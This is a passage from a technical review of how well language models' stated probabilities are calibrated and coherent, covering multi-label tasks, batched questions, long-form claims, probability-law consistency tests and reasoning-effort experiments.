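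Averaging several probabilities has little effect by itself if the model gives them in separate calls. *CHAIN* (2026), a study of forecasting methods, averaged five independent forecasts from DeepSeek-V3, and the ECE over eight datasets fell only from 0.152 to 0.149. The study didn't count extreme answers, so it is only loosely comparable to Jhang's experiment, but it suggests that the large changes there come from asking a model to spread out its estimates within one reply.

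Jhang's experiment also varied whether the sentence giving the new evidence began with "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average shift in 13 of the 15 cases, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In all seven cases from the first two rounds of the study, it also made more answers move in the opposite direction from the one the writers intended, so the reduction was not only due to models giving hearsay less weight. One item was about two college football players, and the extra sentence claimed that all the players were 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B's probability went from 80% to 0% when this was presented as a fact, but from 80% to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said, perhaps because the model dismissed the claim as absurd.

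### When several options are correct

Requiring probabilities to add up to a fixed total makes sense only if exactly one option can be correct. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models (Jev, Liquid's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna) on questions with more than one correct option, and instructed them to choose every correct one. One question was whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the options were ten passages. One passage gave Sharapova's date of birth and another gave Rubin's. Answering the question requires both passages, but all three models gave Rubin's a probability above 0.90 and Sharapova's a probability below 0.10.

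Munot measured the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that models gave to the correct options. The average was between 55 and 74 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the task was to choose software tools, supporting passages, or the articles of a human rights treaty that a state had violated. Some of this gap may be justified, because correct options aren't always equally relevant.

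To rule that out, Munot sent lists of five identical copies of one correct option, differing only in position and a random label. Each copy should get 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which gave the first copy the highest probability in 76% to 98% of their answers. Position in a list can evidently distort a set of probabilities even when the model doesn't write them one after another, as is the case with decision models.

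These errors matter to users who select every option above some cutoff, as one example in TypeSafe's documentation does with a cutoff of 0.25. In 52% to 85% of the lists, the models gave every correct option a higher probability than every incorrect one. But in 28% to 50% of those lists, at least one correct option had a lower probability than an equal split among all the options would have given it. The best cutoffs for lists of ten options were between 0.02 and 0.08, and even these selected exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases.

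When each option gets its own yes/no question, the probabilities no longer have to add up to a fixed total, but this didn't solve the problem. With the best cutoff, the yes/no answers gave exactly the right set in 24% to 54% of cases and beat the list in only one of nine comparisons. Their ECE was low, between 0.03 and 0.09, mainly because most options were clearly wrong and got a probability near zero. Without the probabilities below 0.1, the ECE was between 0.08 and 0.18.

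Making the probabilities add up to a fixed total also gives misleading results when no option is correct. In such cases, Jev and d1 still gave their top option an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.87. Wang and colleagues avoided this on open questions by including "none of the above" as an option. When they removed it, Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501 and GPT-4.1's from 0.100 to 0.126.

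### Changing only the number of probabilities

All these comparisons change something besides the number of probabilities, such as the total, the number of calls or the need to assign weights. A small test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to changing only the number. They asked Qwen3-4B for two guesses, four guesses or a probability for every option on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and didn't require the numbers to sum to 1. The ECE was 0.243 with one answer, 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with every option. Calibration of the top answer therefore improved only slightly when the model gave as many as ten probabilities instead of one. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with two guesses to 69.5% with every option. Telling the model to make the numbers sum to 1 lowered the ECE to 0.091.

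This experiment tested one small model over a narrow range. No published experiment seems to change only the number of probabilities over a wide range, such as from 2 to 100.

Adding options to a question changes the question and lowers the average probability per option, which can reduce the ECE even if the model is no better. A fair test would keep the event fixed and change only the number of probabilities requested. For example, a researcher could ask for tomorrow's highest temperature as a distribution over 2, 10 or 50 ranges, and each time add up the probabilities of all the ranges above 20°C. The total would always refer to the same event, so if it became less accurate as the number of ranges grew, the number of probabilities would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with a separate call for each range would then show whether the loss of accuracy came from stating so many probabilities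 in one reply.

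## Many separate questions or claims handled together

Many tasks require a long list of probabilities that don't have to sum to a fixed total. For example, a comment can express both gratitude and surprise, and the answer to one exam question doesn't limit the answer to the next. Since raising one estimate doesn't require lowering another, all of them can be too high at the same time.

### Rare labels on one text

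Deußer and colleagues benchmarked Jev and found that its calibration depended on the kind of question. When Jev chose one option from a list, the probabilities it gave its top option had an ECE of 0.028 over all answers from 22 datasets, or 0.061 if every dataset counts equally. When each text came with a single yes/no question, the mean probability of "yes" was 0.465, slightly below the true share of 0.518. But when each text came with a set of labels, most of them rare, the mean probability was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041.

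More than four fifths of these label probabilities come from the online comments, which have 28 possible emotions. If the average probability (0.209) and the average share of labels that applied (0.041) held for such a comment, Jev's probabilities would imply 28 × 0.209 = 5.9 emotions, compared with a true average of 28 × 0.041 = 1.1. The ECE was 0.168, which equals the difference between the two averages, and this can happen only if nearly all the errors run in the same direction.

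Earlier estimates can't have caused these errors, because Jev answers each question in a request independently. The two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, received each label in a separate prompt and also gave "yes" too much probability, with ECEs of 0.119 and 0.161.

Deußer and colleagues suggest that a model judging one label at a time doesn't take into account that only one or two of the 28 usually apply. But judging labels separately doesn't by itself explain the errors, because a model that gave each emotion its own frequency as its probability would be perfectly calibrated without considering the other 27. More likely, the models neglected the base rate, which is how often a label applies across all comments. As with the spam filters described earlier, the same wording should lead to a lower probability when the label is rarer. If some wording is ten times as common in comments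 with a label as in comments without it, the probability should be 29% when the label applies to 4% of comments, but a model that assumed 20% would give 71%.

A single rare label can be enough to cause poor calibration. In a test on German consumer contracts, Jev judged whether each clause was legally void, with one question per clause, and only 4.9% of the clauses were void. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.264, worse than with many labels. Underestimates can account for at most 0.049 of that, so most of the error came from probabilities that were too high. Rarity doesn't always have this effect, since the open models had ECEs of about 0.07 on the same clauses.

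Jev still ranked the emotions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.873, so raising the cutoff for "yes" improved its decisions. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 separate examples to choose the cutoff for each label that maximized F1, then applied the cutoffs to new texts. F1 is 1 when the model flags exactly the right labels, and it falls with every miss or false alarm.

| F1 on new texts | Jev, cutoff 0.5 | Jev, tuned | Qwen, cutoff 0.5 | Qwen, tuned | Gemma, cutoff 0.5 | Gemma, tuned |
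|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions in comments | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 8 kinds of unfair clause in terms of service | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Jev's median cutoff for the emotions was 0.86. If probabilities are calibrated, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is never above 0.5, so this is another sign of how inflated Jev's probabilities were. New cutoffs change only the decisions, so the probabilities still add up to about five emotions too many. On the German contracts, tuning the cutoff didn't help at all, because Jev separated void clauses from valid ones too poorly for any cutoff to work well.

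### Several questions in one prompt

A chatbot that receives ten questions in one prompt works through them all in a single reply, so the questions can interact. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested how this affects accuracy. For each of eight models, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times when asked alone. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions into one prompt and compared the results with new runs of the same questions asked alone.

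On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every model was less accurate when prompts contained more questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions per prompt, and some of the smaller models lost far more. The questions were the same, so the drop came from their number. Nearly all the replies stayed within the models' length limits, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

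The likely reason is that the models reasoned less about each question. The amount of reasoning per question fell roughly in proportion to k^m, where k is the number of questions and m had a median of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that rate, each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy and hard questions lost about the same share, but the hard ones had less reasoning beyond what they needed. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, accuracy again fell most on questions that needed long reasoning. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that take little reasoning, one of which consists of factual questions with one-word or numeric answers.

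Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *REST* (2025) tested 34 reasoning models on several problems at once and reported substantial losses in accuracy, even for DeepSeek-R1. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found gains for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. With 15 questions per prompt instead of one, average accuracy over 13 benchmarks rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, while the models used 76% fewer reasoning tokens.

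Part of that gain comes from single questions on which the models reasoned until they ran out of tokens and gave no answer, which the researchers counted as an error. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain comes from one benchmark, on claims about scientific tables, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97%. Srivastava and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a few points on any one benchmark may be chance. The study by Li and colleagues is the better test of whether extra questions make a model fail at something it can do, because it started from questions each model could reliably answer.

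Neither study measured confidence. If a model stated the same confidence in a batch of ten as it did for single questions, a 7-point fall in accuracy would make it 7 points more overconfident. A model that lowered its confidence to reflect its shorter reasoning could stay calibrated. Srivastava and colleagues found that outward signs of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me double-check", fell from 21 occurrences to 1 in the reasoning they analysed, which may suggest that models don't make this adjustment. However, these phrases aren't probability estimates, and accuracy rose in that study.

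Batching also makes the text longer, which might itself change confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a survey's claim that stated confidence becomes more inflated and less reliable as an agent's stored context grows. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversations, stated confidence changed with the number of turns, not with the evidence, though mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The token probability of "True" barely changed when the user only repeated a question or agreed with the answer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of questions or claims, an experiment would need a control prompt padded with text that requires no answer.

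Overconfidence caused by hard tasks can also look like an effect of handling many claims together. ChatGPT gave inflated probabilities to 100 open conjectures, as described earlier, but Khaitan and colleagues did not have it rate the same conjectures one at a time for comparison. They attribute the overconfidence to the model's handling of the mathematics, in which it repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a full proof. The only conjecture it rated at 90% depended on a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

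### Long lists of random draws

A study of random numbers varied the length of a list much more widely. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, such as a bell curve or a variable that is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The models gave the draws either in one reply or in 1,000 separate calls. The researchers measured the distance between the draws and the requested distribution as

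W₁ = ∫ |F_N(x) − F(x)| dx,

where F_N(x) is the share of the N draws that are at most x and F(x) is the correct share. For a variable that is 0 or 1, this is simply the gap between the share of ones and its target.

Draws made in one reply were much better than draws made in separate calls. For the variable with a 0.7 chance of being 1, the median gap was 6 percentage points in one reply and 31 points in separate calls. The median model passed a statistical test on one of the 15 distributions in one reply, while ten of the eleven models passed on none in separate calls. A model writing a list can correct for having already produced too many ones, whereas separate calls tend to return the same answer.

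Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, and two distributions. When a model made all the draws in a single reply, the distance first shrank, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws. They attribute the rise to errors that build up as the model continues from its own output.

That explanation is plausible, but the separate calls cast some doubt on it. Draws in separate calls can't affect each other, so if the calls all work the same way, the expected distance should fall or level off as draws accumulate. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that the distance drifted upward in separate calls too. Chance or a change in the service could explain this, and might also explain part of the rise in the single replies. Their statistical test doesn't settle the matter. It detects smaller mismatches with more draws, so a model whose draws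 were equally poor throughout would look worse as the number of draws grew.

Even a firm result would be weak evidence about stated probabilities, because drawing numbers is a different task. The prompt gave the models the correct probability, 0.7, so they could have stated it by copying it, but they still failed at drawing. Each probability in a list for separate events has its own correct value and should stay the same from run to run, whereas a single draw is neither right nor wrong and should vary. Earlier draws also help a model balance the list, but a probability for one event doesn't help it estimate the probability of an unrelated one.

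### Claims in a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, some true and some false, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of limited use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers have not yet agreed on what confidence and correctness mean for free-form text. A common approach is to split the answer into individual facts and check each one.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) used this approach with seven open models. The models wrote biographies, answered questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described people and things mentioned in real chatbot conversations (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The table gives the ECE for Llama-3-8B's claims.

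| Source of the confidence | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other sampled answers that support the claim | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Token probability of "True", claim alone | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Token probability of "True", claim in context | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Agreement between samples was about equally well calibrated on all three sets, but calibration of the other three sources varied widely by subject. The stated ratings were well calibrated on LongFact and badly calibrated on biographies. Larger models did better on the biographies, where the ECE of the ratings fell from 0.27 to 0.11 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 0.42 to 0.11 between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2. These differences reflect the difficulty of the questions and the ability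 of the models, not the number of claims.

The two middle rows compare a model's judgments of claims with and without context, which was either the passage the claim came from or the prompt that produced it. Context lowered the ECE in eight of nine comparisons, covering three models and three sets of questions, and it never lowered the AUROC. Context can therefore make confidence more accurate. It didn't include the model's earlier ratings, so these results don't show whether those would help or harm.

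The study also reports that calibration was worse for single claims than for whole answers. Much of this gap comes from averaging. For each whole answer, the study averaged the confidence of the claims and compared the result with the share of claims that were true. For example, if an answer has a false claim at 90% and a true one at 50%, the mean squared error of the claims is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. For the whole answer, the mean confidence is 70% and half the claims are true, so the squared error is only 0.04. Averaging can never increase this error, so the gap is not evidence that a model gets worse when it has to judge more claims.

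Confidence also seems to depend on where a claim appears in the answer. When the models judged their own claims, their average confidence declined from the first fifth of an answer to the last. Agreement between samples was lowest in the middle, perhaps because many answers open and close with similar general remarks. The decline in confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't decline with it. In the method that showed each claim alone, a build-up of earlier probabilities can't have caused the decline.

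*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. In one test, the model scores a finished answer sentence by sentence, with its earlier scores included in the input. The two trained models were better calibrated than methods that compare many sampled answers, and about 20 times as fast. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in its text, which made readers' predictions better calibrated. Both papers show that a model can learn to give useful confidence estimates for many claims in one answer, but neither tested the same claims in both short and long lists.

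Without training to state confidence, a model's confidence in individual steps can be almost uninformative on hard problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined the separate claims in solutions to BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. When the leading models of the time stated high confidence in a claim, it was hardly more likely to be correct than when they stated low confidence. These models still had better Brier scores than smaller models trained to state their confidence, because more of their claims were correct.

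## Whether separately asked probabilities fit together

Probabilities that a model gives in separate conversations can't influence one another, but they can contradict each other, and researchers can detect this without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and, in another conversation, a 60% chance of being false. The two answers add up to 130% when they should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is off by 15 points or more.

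A model can be highly coherent without being accurate. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released decision models on 50 laws of probability and choice, such as the rule that when two options are merged, the probability of the merged option must equal the sum of their probabilities. The models' coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A dummy program that ignored the text and gave every permitted answer the same probability scored 89.4, although only 39.8% of its answers were correct.

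### Small biases that add up

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. The models estimated the chance of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, such as

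P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) and

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

As in earlier experiments with people, the result depended on the balance of plus and minus signs. Expressions with equal numbers of each tended to come out near zero. Those with one extra plus sign were too high, and those with two extra were too high by about twice as much.

A pull towards 50% would explain this. Suppose the model states (1 − 2c)p + c when its underlying estimate is p, where c is 0 for no pull and 0.5 for a model that always answers 50%. Each plus term then adds c to the total and each minus term subtracts c, so the net shift is c times the surplus of plus terms. Zhu and Griffiths derive the pull from a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and combine them with a prior expectation centred on 50%. A rival theory, in which noise distorts the imagined cases, fits their data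 about equally well.

The formula also predicts that if exactly one of n options must be true, the stated probabilities sum to 1 + (n − 2)c. If c is 0.05, they sum to 1 for two options, 1.05 for three and 1.40 for ten. A model could therefore pass every test with two options and still give ten options far too much probability in total, even though the pull on each answer is the same.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found a similar pattern in Jev. They used 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between repeated requests would produce. The probabilities of the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts.

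Both errors come largely from the same bias. One of the three labels is correct, so their probabilities should average 0.333, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The excess of 0.047 counts once in the error for a pair and three times in the error for a set of three, where it adds up to 0.14.

A pull towards 50% explains only part of Jev's behaviour. That pull alone would make Jev's probabilities that a label does not apply average about 0.62 instead of the correct 0.667. Jev gave 0.624 when the question named the other two labels ("either Y or Z"), but 0.674 when it used "not X", although both wordings describe the same event.

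Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was biased in the opposite direction. Its token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71, and in 196 of 480 pairs it favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. When it stated probabilities in writing, their sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for its token probabilities.

Jev's incoherence did not depend on how many questions it received at once. When the researchers sent all ten questions about a text in a single request, the average error on pairs was again 0.064. They varied the size of the request but kept the number of labels at three.

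In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam. For 14 of the models, the two answers summed to more than 100%, by an average of 4 to 17 points depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sums fell short of 100% by 5 and 8 points. The excess disappeared in control scenarios whose text stated the probability.

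Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism and a sum below 100% as pessimism, but the sum can't establish either. Swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged, and a model that overestimated success by 10 points and underestimated failure by 10 would appear unbiased. The results do show that many models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names.

They also tested five models on two other laws. The models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone in 0% to 10% of cases. Jev broke the same law in 54% of responses in the test described at the start, so the rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. In the other test, the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker over four steps, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. It reversed direction in 27% to 47% of cases.

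Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects one-step rules more readily than reasoning over several steps. The comparison is weak support for this, because small errors break one law more easily than the other. The chance of "A and B" is often far below the chance of A, so a small error is unlikely to reverse their order, while neighbouring steps of evidence may deserve almost the same probability. A four-step sequence also has three neighbouring pairs that could be in the wrong order. If each pair had an independent 10% chance of being reversed, about 27% of sequences would contain a reversal. Testing sequences of two, four and eight steps would show whether longer ones cause more reversals than independent errors would produce.

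### Two routes to the same probability

A model can estimate the chance of an event directly or build it up from different possibilities. The law of total probability says that both routes must give the same result:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

Here X is the event, each z is one of K possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and P(X | z) is the chance of X if z is true. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on this law of total probability in October 2026. Each test takes 1 + 2K separate calls: one for the direct estimate of X's probability, K for the chances of the possibilities, and K for the chance of X under each.

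One item is about whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. In the prompt, careful news sources report correctly 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also includes the past records of several sources and what each now reports about the plant. One source, the Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open, and the model has to infer from the records whether the Gazette is careful.

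The correct chance that it is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, the plant has a 0.114 chance of closing, and if it is careless, the chance is 0.374. Combining these gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measures the gap, in log-odds, between the probability a model states directly and the one computed from its answers about the parts. If a model gave all the parts correctly, which imply 0.307, but directly answered 0.40, the gap would be ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.307/0.693) = 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

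A gap can arise because a model's answers shift with the wording, even if its judgments agree on average. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest unstable answers, while a gap of +0.3 in all three would suggest a lasting contradiction. The estimate of the persistent part is

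√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is an item's average gap over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Even a model with no lasting contradictions would have average gaps that scatter around zero with variance σ²/3, so the formula subtracts that amount.

| Model | Average gap, all items | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Average gap, linked claims in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
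| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the items and gives large gaps more weight. The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but less of Gemini's.

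The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 83 comparisons per model. For example, the data for Claude Opus 5.5 are compatible with a persistent gap of up to 0.14.

Most of the incoherence came from particular kinds of items. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. One such claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, whose books cover the Cold War. Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap on these items was 0.80, which is as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. When a question about news sources, machine faults or battery tests included every number needed to calculate the answer, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055.

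Six of the seven models had gaps between 0.04 and 0.11 on fault diagnoses described in words, so verbal evidence alone was not the main difficulty. The number of probabilities doesn't explain the pattern either. Six models had smaller gaps on the diagnoses than on the questions about news sources, even though the diagnoses had three possible faults and needed seven calls, while the news questions had two possibilities and needed five. But the items also differ in other ways, and Potash did not vary the number of possibilities while keeping everything else fixed.

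In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the errors of the two routes added together, so when the gap is large, at least one route must have a large error. Both routes can still be wrong when the gap is small. Even when it was at most 0.1, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average.

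The gap also doesn't show whether the direct answer or the one calculated from the parts is wrong. In one item, technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from an older production line. The question asked for the probability that a battery picked at random from both lines would keep its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the correct value for every part, and these values implied 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. That rate ignores the difference between the lines.

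Breaking a question into parts did not usually make the answer more accurate. The answer rebuilt from the parts was closer to the truth in 39% to 49% of all cases, depending on the model. In cases with gaps above 0.5, it was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### More events and more rules

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, varied the number of linked events. They showed the open model GPT-OSS-120B a stock's returns over 60 days and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges, and in each combination of two or three of them. The model judged each of these 14 events in a separate session. In one case, it gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the two together 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. Raising the first two numbers by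 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

They measure incoherence as the smallest number x such that the whole set can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most x. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. Fourteen other models were less coherent, with averages of up to 0.20. More coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores.

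When the researchers added a second stock and questions about both stocks, incoherence rose by 0.0024 over the level for the two stocks' separate questions. Adding questions that linked several days also raised it. But adding events can never lower this measure, because every old rule still applies and there may be new ones to break.

Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, some of the events (four in the sets about two stocks, two in the sets about two days) together made up another event, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. The other sets lacked this rule. The linked sets were more incoherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. This shows that more closely linked questions reveal more contradictions, but the individual probabilities were not necessarily worse, since the linked sets had an additional rule to break.

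Asking for all 14 probabilities in one reply reduced the incoherence to nearly the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped, but asking about pairs of less closely related events made the answers less coherent. A long list can be more consistent than separate answers if the model can work out some of the numbers from others.

### When the parts beat the whole

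In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (July 2026), Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported a case in which asking for more numbers improved accuracy. They repeatedly split a population in two, asked models about the groups, and combined the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population. By the law of total probability, the result should be the same however finely they divide the population.

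The models' direct estimates for a whole population often disagreed with estimates built up from groups within it. When the models simulated the answers of people from each group, estimates built up from finer groups were often closer to real data than the direct estimate. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy. They attribute it to models having relevant information about the groups but not reliably using it when asked about the whole population.

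Averaging could also contribute, because it partly cancels errors that differ between groups, though it doesn't shrink an error that all the groups share. When Jev judged three labels, the probabilities were added instead, so the excess in each one increased the total. Whether small errors grow with the number of estimates therefore depends partly on whether the user averages the estimates or adds them.

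In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) varied the number of parts more directly, though with population counts instead of probabilities. The US census divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups. The researchers asked three models, in separate calls, for the populations of 300 tracts around Chicago and of their 964 block groups. The table gives the typical difference between a model's estimate for a tract and the sum of its estimates for that tract's block groups.

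| Block groups in the tract | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

When a tract has only one block group, the two are the same place, so the label alone changed the estimate. For these places, gpt-6.1-sol's block-group answers had a median of 1,228 people, which is almost the same as the county's median for block groups (1,218) but below the actual median for these places (1,526).

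Shah and colleagues conclude that the models pull each estimate towards a typical size for that kind of area. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the sum grows with the number of block groups, while the tract estimate stays near the size of a typical tract. Simple statistical formulas that estimated each area separately produced much the same pattern. Moving towards a typical value is a sensible way to estimate an unfamiliar quantity, so a mismatch that grows with the number of parts does not mean that the model estimates each part worse.

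The sums of block-group estimates were also more accurate than the direct tract estimates. On half of the tracts, gpt-6.1-sol's direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.20 and its sums by a factor of 1.14. Averaging twelve direct estimates left the error at 1.20, so removing random variation between runs doesn't explain the sums' advantage, although errors specific to each block group may still have cancelled out.

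Some of the improvement may come from learning how many block groups a tract has, since tracts with more block groups usually have more people. The researchers tested this by multiplying the number of block groups by an average size derived from the model's estimate for the county. For gpt-6-luna, this rule had a typical error of a factor of 1.25, better than the direct estimates at 1.32 but worse than the sum at 1.20. For gpt-6.1-sol, the rule did worse than the direct estimates. So the block-group answers contained information beyond how many there were, as Wolf and colleagues' explanation would predict.

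When the models estimated a tract and all its block groups in one reply, the block-group estimates added up almost perfectly to the tract estimate. But all three models were less accurate on block groups than when asked about them separately, and gpt-6.1-sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.20 to 1.26. The models chose a total for the tract and divided it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area.

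Combining parts helps less if the model must also estimate their weights. In Potash's test, the weights were the model's estimates of how likely each possibility was, and these estimates caused much of the error in DeepSeek V4-Pro's rebuilt answers. By contrast, a user can take the weights for a population's age groups from official statistics.

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on what the model is asked about each group. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models predicted opinion survey results more accurately when asked to describe the distribution of answers in the population than when asked to play many individuals, whose replies were then counted. A simulated individual usually gave the same answer on every call. If 60% of a group agree with a statement but every simulated member agrees, the count is 100%,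 however finely the researcher has divided the population.

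## Experiments that vary how long the model reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. As described earlier, a model that answers many questions in one reply tends to reason less about each. If reasoning improves calibration, this could make the probabilities in long lists less well calibrated.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning improves calibration, partly because they vary its length in different ways. Some researchers ask one model the same questions again with a larger reasoning budget. Some keep the settings fixed and compare questions on which the model happened to reason longer with those on which it reasoned less. Others compare models trained to reason at length with models that answer more directly.

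The result also depends on what happens to accuracy. If nearly all of a model's errors are overestimates, its ECE is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so

change in ECE ≈ change in mean confidence − change in accuracy.

Suppose more reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and its confidence from 80% to 85%. Its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, even though its confidence rose. If accuracy had stayed at 50%, the same rise in confidence would have increased the ECE to 0.35.

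### Larger budgets for one model

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average the ECE fell as effort increased, although they conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On the science questions of GPQA, which reasoning can help a model solve, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and the ECE was 5.5 points lower. By the formula above, confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions where reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more.

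On questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels, o3-mini's ECE was 7 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and Claude's was 2 points higher. These increases could have happened without overall calibration getting worse, because accuracy on such questions is zero by definition, so the ECE is just the mean confidence. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at low effort and 67 at high effort. It can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it states 60% for every answer at low effort and 67% at high effort. Its ECE over all 100 questions is zero both times, but on the questions it always gets wrong, its ECE rises from 0.60 to 0.67, the same 7 points as for o3-mini. Still, o3-mini did become more confident in some false answers, which could mislead users.

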